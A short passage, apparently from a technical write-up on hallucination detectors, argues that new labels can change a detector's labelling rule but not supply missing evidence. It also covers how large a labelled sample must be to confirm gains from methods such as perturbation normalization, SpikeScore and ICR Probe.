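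Of the four remedies, only new labels can teach a detector a different labelling rule. They can't supply evidence the detector never receives, such as a function in another file, and a few hundred labels are unlikely to teach a small classifier to do arithmetic with tables.

Users of the other methods also need labels to check whether the method works in their own domain. A sample of 100 hallucinated and 100 sound examples can confirm a gain as large as the 0.34 to 0.41 from perturbation normalization, but it is too small to show whether SpikeScore or ICR Probe performs better.
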